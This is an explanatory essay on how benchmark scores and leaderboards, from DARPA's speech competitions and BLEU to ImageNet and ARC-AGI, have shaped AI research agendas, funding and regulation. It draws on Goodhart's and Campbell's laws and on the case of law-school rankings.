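# How headline metrics have steered AI research agendas and policy attention

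## How can a single number steer a research field?

AI researchers compare their systems by publishing their scores on shared tests, and a few of those scores have become familiar to investors, journalists and legislators who never ran the tests. One such test is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a high score on it. A high score is commercially useful, though the solved puzzles are not, because many readers take it as a sign of general reasoning ability.

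A headline metric is a single number that people outside the group that produced it treat as a summary of AI progress or risk. Many headline metrics come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. In MNIST, a simple benchmark from 1998, the task is to identify handwritten digits in small grey images. Researchers train a program on 60,000 images, then score it by the share of another 10,000 that it identifies correctly. Those 10,000 are the held-out test set, which researchers keep out of training and use only for scoring. A leaderboard is a public ranking of programs by score, and the best score so far is the state of the art. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, or 13 mistakes in 10,000. Researchers regard the benchmark as essentially solved.

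What does such a score license anyone to conclude? In the usual notation, the error of a program $f$ on $n$ test images is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is the correct digit, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This average is a good estimate of the program's error on new images of the same kind if nobody trained on the test images, if they are a random sample from some larger pile, and if there are enough of them. For a program with a true error rate of 0.13%, the typical sampling error on 10,000 images is about 0.036 percentage points, or between three and four images. So even under ideal conditions, the top few places on a leaderboard can come down to luck.

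A post office wants a machine that can read the address on a damp envelope. MNIST accuracy is at best a proxy for that, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure, so it depends on the claim as much as on the test. MNIST accuracy is a good measure of reading tidy, separate digits but a poor measure of reading handwriting. Freiesleben and Zezulka make the same point about ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of photographs. Inferring performance on other photo collections from an ImageNet score requires evidence beyond the score itself, and so does the further inference to "progress in image classification".

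### How a score changes what people do

A number steers a research field when people change what they work on, fund or regulate and would not have done so, or not at that time, without it. This could happen in several ways, which reinforce one another.

The most basic way a single number steers a field is by getting researchers to agree on a problem. AI researchers have always quarrelled, and Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, argues that benchmarks calm these disputes because two camps with incompatible theories can still agree on which program made fewer errors. Researchers began using benchmarks partly under pressure from funders such as the US defence research agency DARPA, which wanted proof of progress. But Campolo cites the linguist Mark Liberman's recollection that researchers who had at first objected to the funders' rankings were soon scoring themselves as often as they could.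 Liberman compared this to gambling and called the cycle "addictive". Campolo adds that evaluation results alone cannot explain why a field chose one benchmark over another. The field makes that choice before there are results to compare, and it determines what researchers work on.

Once researchers agree on a metric, improving on it becomes something like an entry requirement for new methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the convention that a new method is justified largely by beating the state of the art. The phrase describes a norm, not a count of which papers reviewers accepted, but it would be surprising if the norm didn't influence reviewers. Private scepticism seems to do little to reduce the influence of rankings. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of computer scientists, found that they distrust leaderboard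 rankings but still use them as a rough aid to decisions. The influence of leaderboards varied more with the culture of the subfield than with personal attitudes, as one would expect if researchers are mostly anticipating what their colleagues will ask for.

Benchmark scores influence spending when buyers cannot judge a product themselves. Campolo describes how mainframe buyers in the 1960s, who were in this position, used standard benchmark scores to justify the expense. Investors in AI companies and customers choosing a chatbot are not much better placed today. This is why scores appear in product launches, where Eriksson and colleagues find that benchmarks play a central role. It is also why there is commercial interest in the Arena rating, which a public website estimates from people's votes between pairs of anonymous chatbot answers. Journalists spread the scores further. *The Benchmark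 Trap* (2026) counts them among the groups that rely on benchmark results, and observes that they also perpetuate leaderboards by drawing on them.

Once a high score helps sell a model, developers have a reason to train for it. Much of this is innocent. A team with five versions of a model keeps the one that scores best, and over many rounds this fits the model to the test. But *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) connects the pursuit of state-of-the-art scores with selective reporting and outright gaming. Training data can also contain test questions or answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending it when the training data is a large part of the internet.

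Legislators need something different, a criterion they can write into law, and "very capable" is hard to enforce. The European Union's AI Act therefore includes benchmarks in its criteria for classifying general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, as Eriksson and colleagues note. It also sets a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

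The standard warning about steering by a single number comes from monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped show that the British money supply had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this finding as one reason to abolish its direct limits on lending. Banks then competed hard for deposits, the broad measure of money rose sharply in 1972 and 1973, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of its discovery. A narrower measure, which the Bank had not preferred, continued to follow its earlier pattern.

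Other countries had similar trouble. Oil shocks and inflation could account for some of it, but in a recollection reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdowns were worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. He turned this into a law in July 1975, at a Sydney conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, though he meant it as a throwaway line. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) quotes the original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997 and is a good deal stronger, because it omits Goodhart's "tend to".

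Hennessy and Goodhart also work out how large the damage should be in a simple case. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a formula that gives weight $\beta$ to some feature, and an applicant can inflate that feature by an amount $a$ at a cost of $\frac{c}{2}a^2$. The applicant gains $\beta a$ in score, so the best choice is $a = \beta/c$, and the score comes out too high by

$$\beta \cdot \frac{\beta}{c} = \frac{\beta^2}{c}.$$

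Doubling the weight quadruples the error. If inflating a score is equally hard for all applicants, every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and the lender can subtract the excess. Applicants must still keep inflating their scores, because anyone who stops falls behind, and their effort is wasted. If some applicants can inflate their scores more easily than others, the ranking can also be wrong. The model covers only faked improvement, which limits its use for AI, because a laboratory that trains hard for a benchmark may well end up with a better system.

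The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the mid-1970s from the evaluation of social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the greater its tendency "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". It goes further than Goodhart's version, which concerns only the indicator. One of Campbell's cases resembles the contamination of AI benchmarks. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that raising the score on that test was the agreed goal. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lost their value when the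 score became the goal of the teaching.

### The law schools

American law schools are the best-documented case of a ranking changing what it ranks. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked them every year since 1990, using a formula that combines reputation surveys, entrants' test scores and grades, graduates' employment and the school's resources. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, admissions officers and other staff for a 2007 study, *Rankings and Reactivity*. They use "reactivity" to mean people changing their behaviour because they are being measured.

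They describe two mechanisms. The first is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a trivial difference in score puts one school a few places above another, good applicants notice, and the next year's entrants make the difference real. Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* gave statistical evidence that a school's rank affected where students applied and enrolled, and that the resulting change in the student body could feed into the school's later rank. The second mechanism is commensuration, the conversion of unlike qualities into amounts on one scale. A school that trained local public defenders and a school that trained corporate lawyers had been different kinds of place, but the ranking reduced that difference to a gap of forty places.

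The schools responded by working out which components of the formula they could change. They set targets for entrants' test scores and shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to students who would raise the average. Careers offices spent time chasing employment data that they might have spent advising students. Schools also gamed the formula by moving applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which it did not count, and by hiring their own unemployed graduates for short periods. They invited applications from people they expected to reject, because a lower acceptance rate made them look more selective.

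Moving students to part-time enrollment, where a magazine doesn't count them, is strong evidence that the ranking influences schools. The practice has no educational justification, so the formula is the only sensible explanation for it. Recruiting cleverer students is weaker evidence, since a dean might want them anyway. Interviews alone could also mislead, because people can use an unpopular ranking to excuse an unpopular decision.

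### Telling steering from coincidence

AI is a harder case than law schools. The systems really have improved, enormously, over the same years in which people were chasing the scores, and a score that goes up while the field changes may only have recorded the change. A claim that a number steered the field should therefore face four questions:

1. Did effort move after the number became prominent?
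2. Do those who moved name it as a reason?
3. Did effort go to what the number counts rather than what it stands for?
4. Would cheaper computation, more data or a better method explain the move anyway?

Timing is the easiest evidence of a metric's influence to check, and probably the least informative. People tend to build benchmarks for problems that are just becoming solvable, so researchers may already be turning to a problem before its leaderboard opens. Scientists' own accounts help, although scientists simplify their histories, and a metric is a neater explanation than years of disorganized work.

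A mismatch between what the number counts and what it stands for is much better evidence of influence, as the part-time law students show. Finding no mismatch suggests that the number is a good proxy, but doesn't show whether it has influence. If a benchmark had perfect construct validity, everyone could be chasing the score and their effort would still go where it should.

Most claims that a metric steered AI research are difficult to defend against rival explanations. Computation has become cheaper almost every year, which would have changed the field with or without leaderboards. The best way to address this is a comparison like Goodhart's, between a measure the authorities had chosen and one they had not, in the same economy and the same years. In AI, that means comparing two problems that had the same hardware and methods available, only one of which had a famous metric.

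Judged by these questions, the ARC-AGI episode is a modest case of a number steering research. OpenAI's spending on the test run is hard to explain unless the company wanted a high score. It is much less clear whether the benchmark also led OpenAI to build models that reason at length, because those models were also better at mathematics and programming, which the company already had good reason to want.

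## Why did AI research begin to organise itself around scores?

For a long time American AI researchers did not need a good score to get money. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the first computing programme at the defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) from 1962 to 1964, preferred to fund people rather than projects. In 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million, worth more than $20 million in 2023, and much of it went to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history based on archives and 45 interviews, Koch and Peterson (2024) describe grants of two to three million dollars a year to Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT for decades afterwards, with few conditions. Several language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) also recalled "patient money" from DARPA that required no deliverables.

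The arrangement gave the agency few ways to assess the work it was getting. Koch and Peterson draw on a history that DARPA commissioned. According to that history, programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to judge the research, and researchers had an understanding not to embarrass one another. The managers therefore relied on how researchers presented their work, taking a confident talk that held the audience as a good sign and sweating as a bad one.

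### John Pierce's complaint

John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had already attacked this kind of research from outside. He led a US National Academy of Sciences committee whose 1966 report on machine translation was polite but pessimistic, and wanted money to go to realistic, fairly short-range goals. In 1969 Pierce wrote a much ruder letter about speech recognition to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared the field's appeal to investors with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and said that most of its researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

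Along with the insults, Pierce made a serious point about method. He wrote that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody could learn much from either outcome. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, drafted a reply that November. He argued, among other things, that a program taking spoken commands could, like a person, use knowledge of which messages made sense, so it need not understand English in general.

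Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, blames Pierce for the loss of funding that followed, and Koch and Peterson largely agree. The timing fits only loosely, because DARPA paid for a large speech programme in the early 1970s, after the letter, and the long gap in American funding for speech recognition and machine translation ran from about 1975 to 1986. Disappointment with that programme probably also mattered. But Pierce had described what a sceptical funder would want to see, which became relevant in the mid-1980s, when DARPA had to satisfy sceptics.

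### The Common Task Framework

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed that research groups compete to transcribe recordings they had never heard. His successor Charles Wayne, who had just come from the National Security Agency, turned the idea into regular competitions. The system became known as the Common Task Framework or, less respectfully, as "bake-offs".

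It worked as follows. The sponsor first chose a task narrow enough to measure, such as transcribing sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Every group received the same recordings, with correct transcripts, to develop its system on. A neutral body, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), kept back other recordings for the test. When the groups had run their systems on these, a fixed rule compared the output with the correct transcripts. For speech the usual rule is the word error rate,

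$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$ is the number of words the system got wrong, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words actually spoken. If the speaker says "ships in the gulf" and the system prints "chips in gulf", that is one substitution and one deletion in four words, or 50%. The two mistakes cost the same, although a naval officer would care much more about the first.

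Finally, the groups had to disclose their methods. Koch and Peterson describe Sears's plan as a contest in which the winner got the grant but everyone had to share what they had done. The surviving proceedings describe a more cooperative programme. Baumann (1986), in *Speech Recognition*, records Sears telling a workshop of more than forty people that cooperation was the essence of the programme, and that groups should use whatever worked regardless of who had invented it. Frederick Jelinek of IBM, a guest at the workshop, warned that researchers would find this hard. Without the disclosure rule, DARPA would still have learned which group was ahead, but the other groups would have learned very little.

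Each of these parts answers one of Pierce's objections. Fixed data and a fixed rule make the work an experiment, and the hidden test makes it difficult to fool the funder, or oneself. An earlier episode had shown the value of common data. In the early 1960s two Bell Labs researchers collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people, and one of them, W. H. Highleyman, later posted the collection to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. Orr and Kang (2024) report in *AI as a Sport* that when the two men ran another team's character-recognition method on these characters, its accuracy was 19.6%, compared with the 78.4% its inventors had reported. This doesn't show that the inventors were dishonest, since their own characters may have been easier, but the gap became apparent only when someone ran the method on common data.

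### The speech competitions of 1987 and 1988

The first competition had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon's approach depended on human knowledge of speech. Baumann's proceedings describe how its researchers studied pictures of sound, sorted them into piles by hand and chose the features that seemed to separate one consonant from another. They wrote rules to locate each sound and classifiers to label it. They claimed the advantage of being able to look at a mistake and understand why the system had made it.

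BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, entered a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats speech as a series of hidden states, roughly pieces of sounds. Each state has some probability of producing a given stretch of audio and some probability of passing to the next state. A computer estimates these probabilities from recordings, then finds the word sequence that best accounts for a new recording. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s. According to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, theory-minded linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering".

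BBN won narrowly in 1987, to general surprise. In 1988 five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won decisively.

The 1987 result deserves less weight than it usually gets, because the two systems were tested under different conditions. BBN reported in March on 100 sentences from four speakers, using a system that had to be trained on each speaker's voice. Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later on a different 100 sentences, from ten speakers, and its researchers were pursuing the harder goal of recognising any speaker. A narrow win under those conditions is weak evidence that one method was better. The wider contest of 1988 is much better evidence, and Koch and Peterson are probably right that it settled a question that years of argument had not. A statistical model with no knowledge of phonetics succeeded, although linguists had good theoretical reasons to think it would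 fail.

Scores probably did more to restore funding for speech research than to change its methods. Hidden Markov models were already part of the DARPA programme in February 1986, when BBN and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory both presented work on them. Computers had also become fast enough, and recordings plentiful enough, to train them properly. The method would very likely have spread without a competition, though perhaps more slowly. On funding, Liberman thinks no other kind of speech programme could have got American money at the time, because only one that measured its results was safe from Pierce's charge of "glamour" and "deceit". That is one participant's judgment, but it fits the long funding drought before 1986 and the nearly continuous funding after it. Researchers soon learned to report their scores, and in its final report to DARPA, BBN announced "the highest recognition accuracy to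 date" on the standard government test.

Other fields followed at different speeds. In 1992 DARPA and NIST began a similar series of evaluations for searching text. Many of the language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* place the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, well after the speech competitions. One credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, and summed up his attitude as "show me the metrics". Freiesleben and Zezulka also argue that DARPA had the authority and resources to make the framework a norm. But some of the interviewees said that their field had grown too large for people to judge work by knowing who had done it, and that scores let strangers compare results. If so, something like the framework would have been useful even with a more patient funder.

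### Chess and the racing fruit flies

Computer chess came to focus on winning, though nobody at DARPA planned this. Researchers took up the game in the 1950s because they thought a program that played well would have to think somewhat as people do. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. By the mid-1960s people were calling chess the "Drosophila of AI", after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity.

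*Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by the historian Nathan Ensmenger, argues that choosing chess changed AI in the 1970s in a similar way to how choosing the fruit fly changed genetics. The fruit fly favoured the questions it was good for answering. Chess has clear rules and an unarguable result, which made it ideal for tournaments. It also suits a simple procedure called minimax, in which the program tries each move, each possible reply, and so on to a fixed depth. It then gives every position at that depth a rough numerical value and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest replies.

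Chess programmers found that their programs won more games when they searched deeper. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead by one more move from each side means examining some 1,200 times as many positions, unless the program uses shortcuts. Faster machines and better shortcuts therefore reliably improved play, whereas programs designed to imitate a master's judgment mostly lost. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching up to about 200 million positions a second. Today a chess program on an ordinary phone can beat any human player.

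Reviewing a book about Deep Blue in *Science* that year, McCarthy compared computer chess to a genetics in which researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He objected that winning had replaced learning how intelligence works as the aim. He was not against measurement, and had pleaded for more rigorous evaluation in his 1984 presidential address to the American AI association.

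Playing strength in chess was supposed to stand for something like human thought, and effort went into the part of it that tournaments rewarded. This is good evidence of steering by the standard applied to the law schools, which moved weaker applicants to part-time courses that the rankings ignored. McCarthy's complaint is less convincing as a criticism of the programmers. They had discovered that excellent chess does not require human-like thought, a real finding that many people in 1957 would have bet against.

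### Counting words in translations

Machine translation got its headline metric later. Translations are hard to score because a sentence can have many good ones. Human judges can cope with this, but they are slow and expensive. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, an automatic score that measures how closely a system's output overlaps with human translations.

BLEU counts the share of single words in the output that also appear in a human translation, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. A repeated word earns credit only as often as it occurs in the human version, so a system can't score well by printing "the the the". The score is

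$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the four shares, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the human translation. The first factor penalises output that is too short.

Suppose the human translation is "the minister rejected the offer on Thursday" and a system produces "the minister refused the offer on Thursday". Six of its seven words match, as do four of its six pairs of adjacent words, two of five triples and one of four runs of four. The score is about 0.49. If the system had written "accepted" instead of "refused", the score would be the same, though the meaning would be the opposite.

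Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, often with several human translations of each sentence, so many of the accidents that distort scores for single sentences average out. The original experiments found that BLEU agreed closely with human judges on a handful of systems. BLEU also held up better than people expected when systems were optimised for it. In 2003 Franz Och showed how to tune a translation system automatically to raise its BLEU score, and the translations mostly improved rather than becoming rubbish that happened to contain the right phrases.

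However, BLEU gave some systems very misleading scores. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn looked at a 2005 NIST evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, where the entry that human judges ranked first came only sixth by BLEU. That entry was unusual because English speakers who knew no Arabic had helped to choose and edit its phrases. But they also found that BLEU greatly underrated Systran, a fully automatic rule-based system, compared with statistical ones. This second case is more worrying because it suggests that researchers who relied on BLEU could make steady progress with one approach while undervaluing another. BLEU was fairly reliable for comparing two versions of a similar system, which was most of researchers' daily work, but unreliable for comparing different kinds of system. Researchers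 have since developed learned metrics that agree better with human judges.

### Was it worth the loss of autonomy?

Koch and Peterson think that AI gave up what they call "organic" evaluation, which scientists in most fields guard carefully. Under it, scientists choose their own problems, and a result gains acceptance slowly, through peer review and use, for a mixture of reasons such as explanatory power, simplicity or novelty. Benchmarking replaced much of this with predictive accuracy alone. DARPA chose the problems, broke them into tasks, invited companies to compete with universities and offered money as the prize, and one speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again".

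Researchers did lose autonomy, but only some of them had ever had it. Edward Feigenbaum, who benefited from the old system and remembered its planning meetings fondly, also recalled that outsiders saw students of Minsky, Simon or a few others as "in" and everyone else as out. Scores on a hidden test did not depend on who a researcher's supervisor was. Orr and Kang note that some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA funding, which suggests that they found the comparisons valuable in themselves. After thirty years, autonomy had also not led the main schools of AI to agree on what would count as progress.

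The government did not keep permanent control of the tasks either. In *Benchmarking*, Church, Liberman and Kordoni (2021) observe that leadership used to come more from the top, whereas benchmarks now tend to grow from the bottom up. Companies also began to set their own problems. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental business, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its existing system. More than 50,000 people took part. The winning entry of 2009 combined 104 algorithms, but Netflix never put it into service because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. By then Netflix was also streaming films and could see what people watched, so predicting their star ratings mattered less.

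Statisticians recommend locking test data away, as the early speech programme did, but machine learning researchers increasingly put their test sets online. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because by the usual rules they should not have worked.

Up to about 2011, the gains look larger than the losses. Researchers judged methods mainly by accuracy, but they valued other qualities too. Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, asked for papers that evaluated methods theoretically and psychologically as well as by experiment. Many authors published learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so favour methods that learn from little data. Decision trees, Bayesian models, support vector machines and neural networks all had supporters, and Koch and Peterson's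 counts of published papers show them going in and out of fashion. This variety was possible partly because each family of methods could get a reasonably competitive score with the computers and datasets of the time, so a researcher who preferred one for its simplicity or its mathematics did not have to give up much accuracy.

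## Did ImageNet's error rate cause the turn to deep learning?

AI research methods became less varied soon after 2011. By 2013 most entrants in the ImageNet challenge, computer vision's main competition, were using deep neural networks, and large companies were competing to hire the people who could train them. The usual explanation is a single score that a team from Toronto achieved in the 2012 challenge.

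ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and paid online workers checked that each photograph was in the right category. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest, which used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. The contest followed the Common Task Framework of DARPA's speech competitions, including the hidden test.

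Labelling every object in a million photographs would have cost too much, so each one has a single official label. Suppose a photograph shows a strawberry and an apple, and the label is "strawberry". A program that answers "apple" is right about the picture but wrong about the label. The organisers therefore gave programs five guesses per photograph. The guesses "apple, fig, lemon, bowl, strawberry" count as correct, whereas "apple, fig, lemon, bowl, orange" count as a mistake. The top-5 error is the share of test photographs for which all five guesses miss:

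$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j=1,\dots,5} d(c_{ij}, C_i),$$

where $C_i$ is the label of photograph $i$, $c_{ij}$ is the program's $j$-th guess, and $d$ is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise.

Under top-5 error, a program is wrong if none of its five guesses matches the image's label, even when all five are plausible. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photograph of a dog sitting on a street, for which a program guesses two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. The organisers at first also published two other measures. One allowed a single guess (top-1 error), and the other penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures put the entrants in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

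Russakovsky and colleagues report the winning scores up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives those for 2015 and 2017.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two American universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
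| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The runner-up in 2012, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, almost ten points behind AlexNet. Without AlexNet, the best score that year would have been slightly worse than the year before, although the organisers had changed some of the categories. Luck in the choice of test photographs can't explain the gap, because the 99.9% confidence intervals are 16.0–16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7–26.7% for the runner-up. The 15.3% error often quoted for AlexNet comes from an entry that had trained on extra ImageNet photographs.

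The programmers of AlexNet's rivals decided how to summarise the edges and textures in a photograph, and a fairly simple classifier then learned to sort the summaries. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through a series of layers, each sliding small filters across the previous layer's output. Training adjusts the filters, so nobody has to specify what an ear or a wheel looks like. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student, trained it for about six days on two graphics cards that cost around $500 each, according to *Stories That Build the Future*.

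### Where the human error rate came from

ImageNet's best-known comparison is with a human error rate, usually given as 5.1%, that comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues report that this annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about a minute each. The annotator chose five categories for each photograph from a list of 1,000, with 13 example photographs beside each name. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 photographs, mislabelled 12.0% of 258 photographs, and nearly half of those mistakes came from overlooking the right category. If a photograph counts as correct when either annotator got it right, the human error rate falls to 2.4%.

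In February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, the first published result below the human annotator's 5.1%. The sampling error on the human figure is about 0.6 points, so a lead of less than 0.2 points was no evidence that the program was better than even that one annotator. The paper warned against generalizing its result to human vision as a whole. ResNet's 3.57% later that year was a much more convincing win over the annotator, but the test covers a narrow range of skill, and more than 120 of its categories are dog breeds. Failure to tell similar animals apart accounted for 37% of the annotator's mistakes and only 7% of GoogLeNet's. The annotator never missed small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, but GoogLeNet often did.

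### What changed after 2012

The methods used in the challenge changed almost at once. AlexNet was one of six entries in 2012. In 2013, 24 teams entered, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. In 2014, 36 teams entered, and almost all used them. Many entrants cited the AlexNet paper as a key reference for their method, so there is written evidence of its influence.

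Google's spending is harder to interpret. Krizhevsky, his fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton set up a company, DNNresearch, in 2012. On 12 March 2013 the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* announced the company's sale without disclosing the price. The announcement says the students had greatly improved object recognition, but also lists speech and language as important uses. It adds that Google had recently given Hinton's group $600,000 for work on neural networks.

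A more dramatic account of the sale came out years later. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, places it in a hotel room at Lake Tahoe in December 2012. In Metz's account, the Chinese search company Baidu first offered $12 million, and Hinton then ran an auction by email among Baidu, Google, Microsoft and the London start-up DeepMind. The price of $44 million appears in BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, an online article that draws on Metz's book. If the account is right, four companies were bidding for three people who had no product within months of the ImageNet result. It is plausible, but it rests largely on what participants remembered after the sale's importance had become clear.

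People who explained the purchase at the time often gave reasons other than ImageNet. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told *Wired* that Hinton's work had "revolutionized language understanding and language translation", and pointed to a Microsoft demonstration that turned spoken English into Chinese. The University of Washington (2013) reposted the comment without mentioning ImageNet. Peter Norvig of Google, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact*, recalled attracting Hinton with the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

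Other companies were hiring too. Braun (2014), a blog post from that January, noted that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, had joined Facebook in December 2013 to run its research centre, and that Amazon had opened a machine learning laboratory. These dates fit the story that ImageNet set off a rush for talent, but they don't show why the companies made these moves.

The evidence is even thinner for graphics processors. AlexNet's use of them was obvious publicity, and by August 2015 the chipmaker Nvidia and IBM's cloud business were supplying computing resources to registered teams, according to a notice from ImageNet (2015). Nvidia evidently thought the contest was worth supporting, but that does not show how many processors laboratories bought because of a score, or how many they would have bought anyway for speech recognition or scientific computing.

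### Would deep learning have taken over anyway?

Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that ImageNet was "inseparable from the deep learning revolution". The best argument for this is that researchers had known about neural networks for decades but mostly did not believe in them, because they thought the networks took too much computation and lacked theoretical elegance. They could dismiss supporters' theories and hand-picked demonstrations, but a ten-point lead on a hidden test was much harder to dismiss. A Swiss team had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011 with convolutional networks trained on graphics processors, and most vision researchers carried on as before. ImageNet was a bigger and harder test, and the field was watching it.

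*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) bears on how entrenched the doubters were. It followed 5,359 scientists who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. The researchers used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how closely each scientist's papers in a given year resembled that person's earlier ones. They compared this score with the number of papers the scientist published that year and how highly those papers ranked by citations. They mainly compared different years of the same person's career, and they allowed for the number and standing of co-authors.

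Before AlexNet, sticking to familiar work made no clear difference to citations. From 2013, work that was ten points closer to a scientist's past work was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentiles lower, but also with roughly 0.3 more papers a year. Scientists who had been successful, or who worked in established teams, adapted more slowly. This is useful evidence of inertia because it suggests that the most influential people in the field had to be pushed, but it is much weaker evidence that ImageNet caused the shift. Bao and colleagues date the shift by AlexNet, but anything else that made deep learning attractive at the end of 2012 would have produced much the same pattern in their data. They also cite a 2015 review by LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that called AlexNet the catalyst. All three had a stake in that account, and Hinton co-wrote the AlexNet paper.

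Speech recognition gives the first reason to doubt that ImageNet caused the turn to deep learning. Slides for a June 2014 conference talk, later posted by Microsoft (2017), describe deep learning's effect on speech technology and quote a press report that Google had used it to "slash the error rate" of its voice recognition. The same report mentions that Google had built a network in 2012 that taught itself to recognise cats. Google, at least, did not need ImageNet to become interested in deep learning. Speech researchers had the same hardware and many of the same ideas as vision researchers, and they were moving to deep networks without help from ImageNet.

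Speech recognition researchers, though, had been reporting word error rates on standard tests since the 1980s, so they too could see when a new method was better. Their example shows that deep learning could win over a field without ImageNet, but it doesn't show whether the same would have happened in a field with no benchmark at all.

Computer vision already had a shared benchmark before ImageNet. The PASCAL VOC challenge had run since 2005, but its 2010 edition had 20 categories and about 20,000 photographs, compared with ImageNet's 1,000 categories and well over a million photographs. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, so it needed a great deal of data and might well not have stood out on a small collection. ImageNet provided both training data and a score. The data helped to make AlexNet work, and would have done so without a leaderboard. The score only affected how quickly other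 people noticed AlexNet's success.

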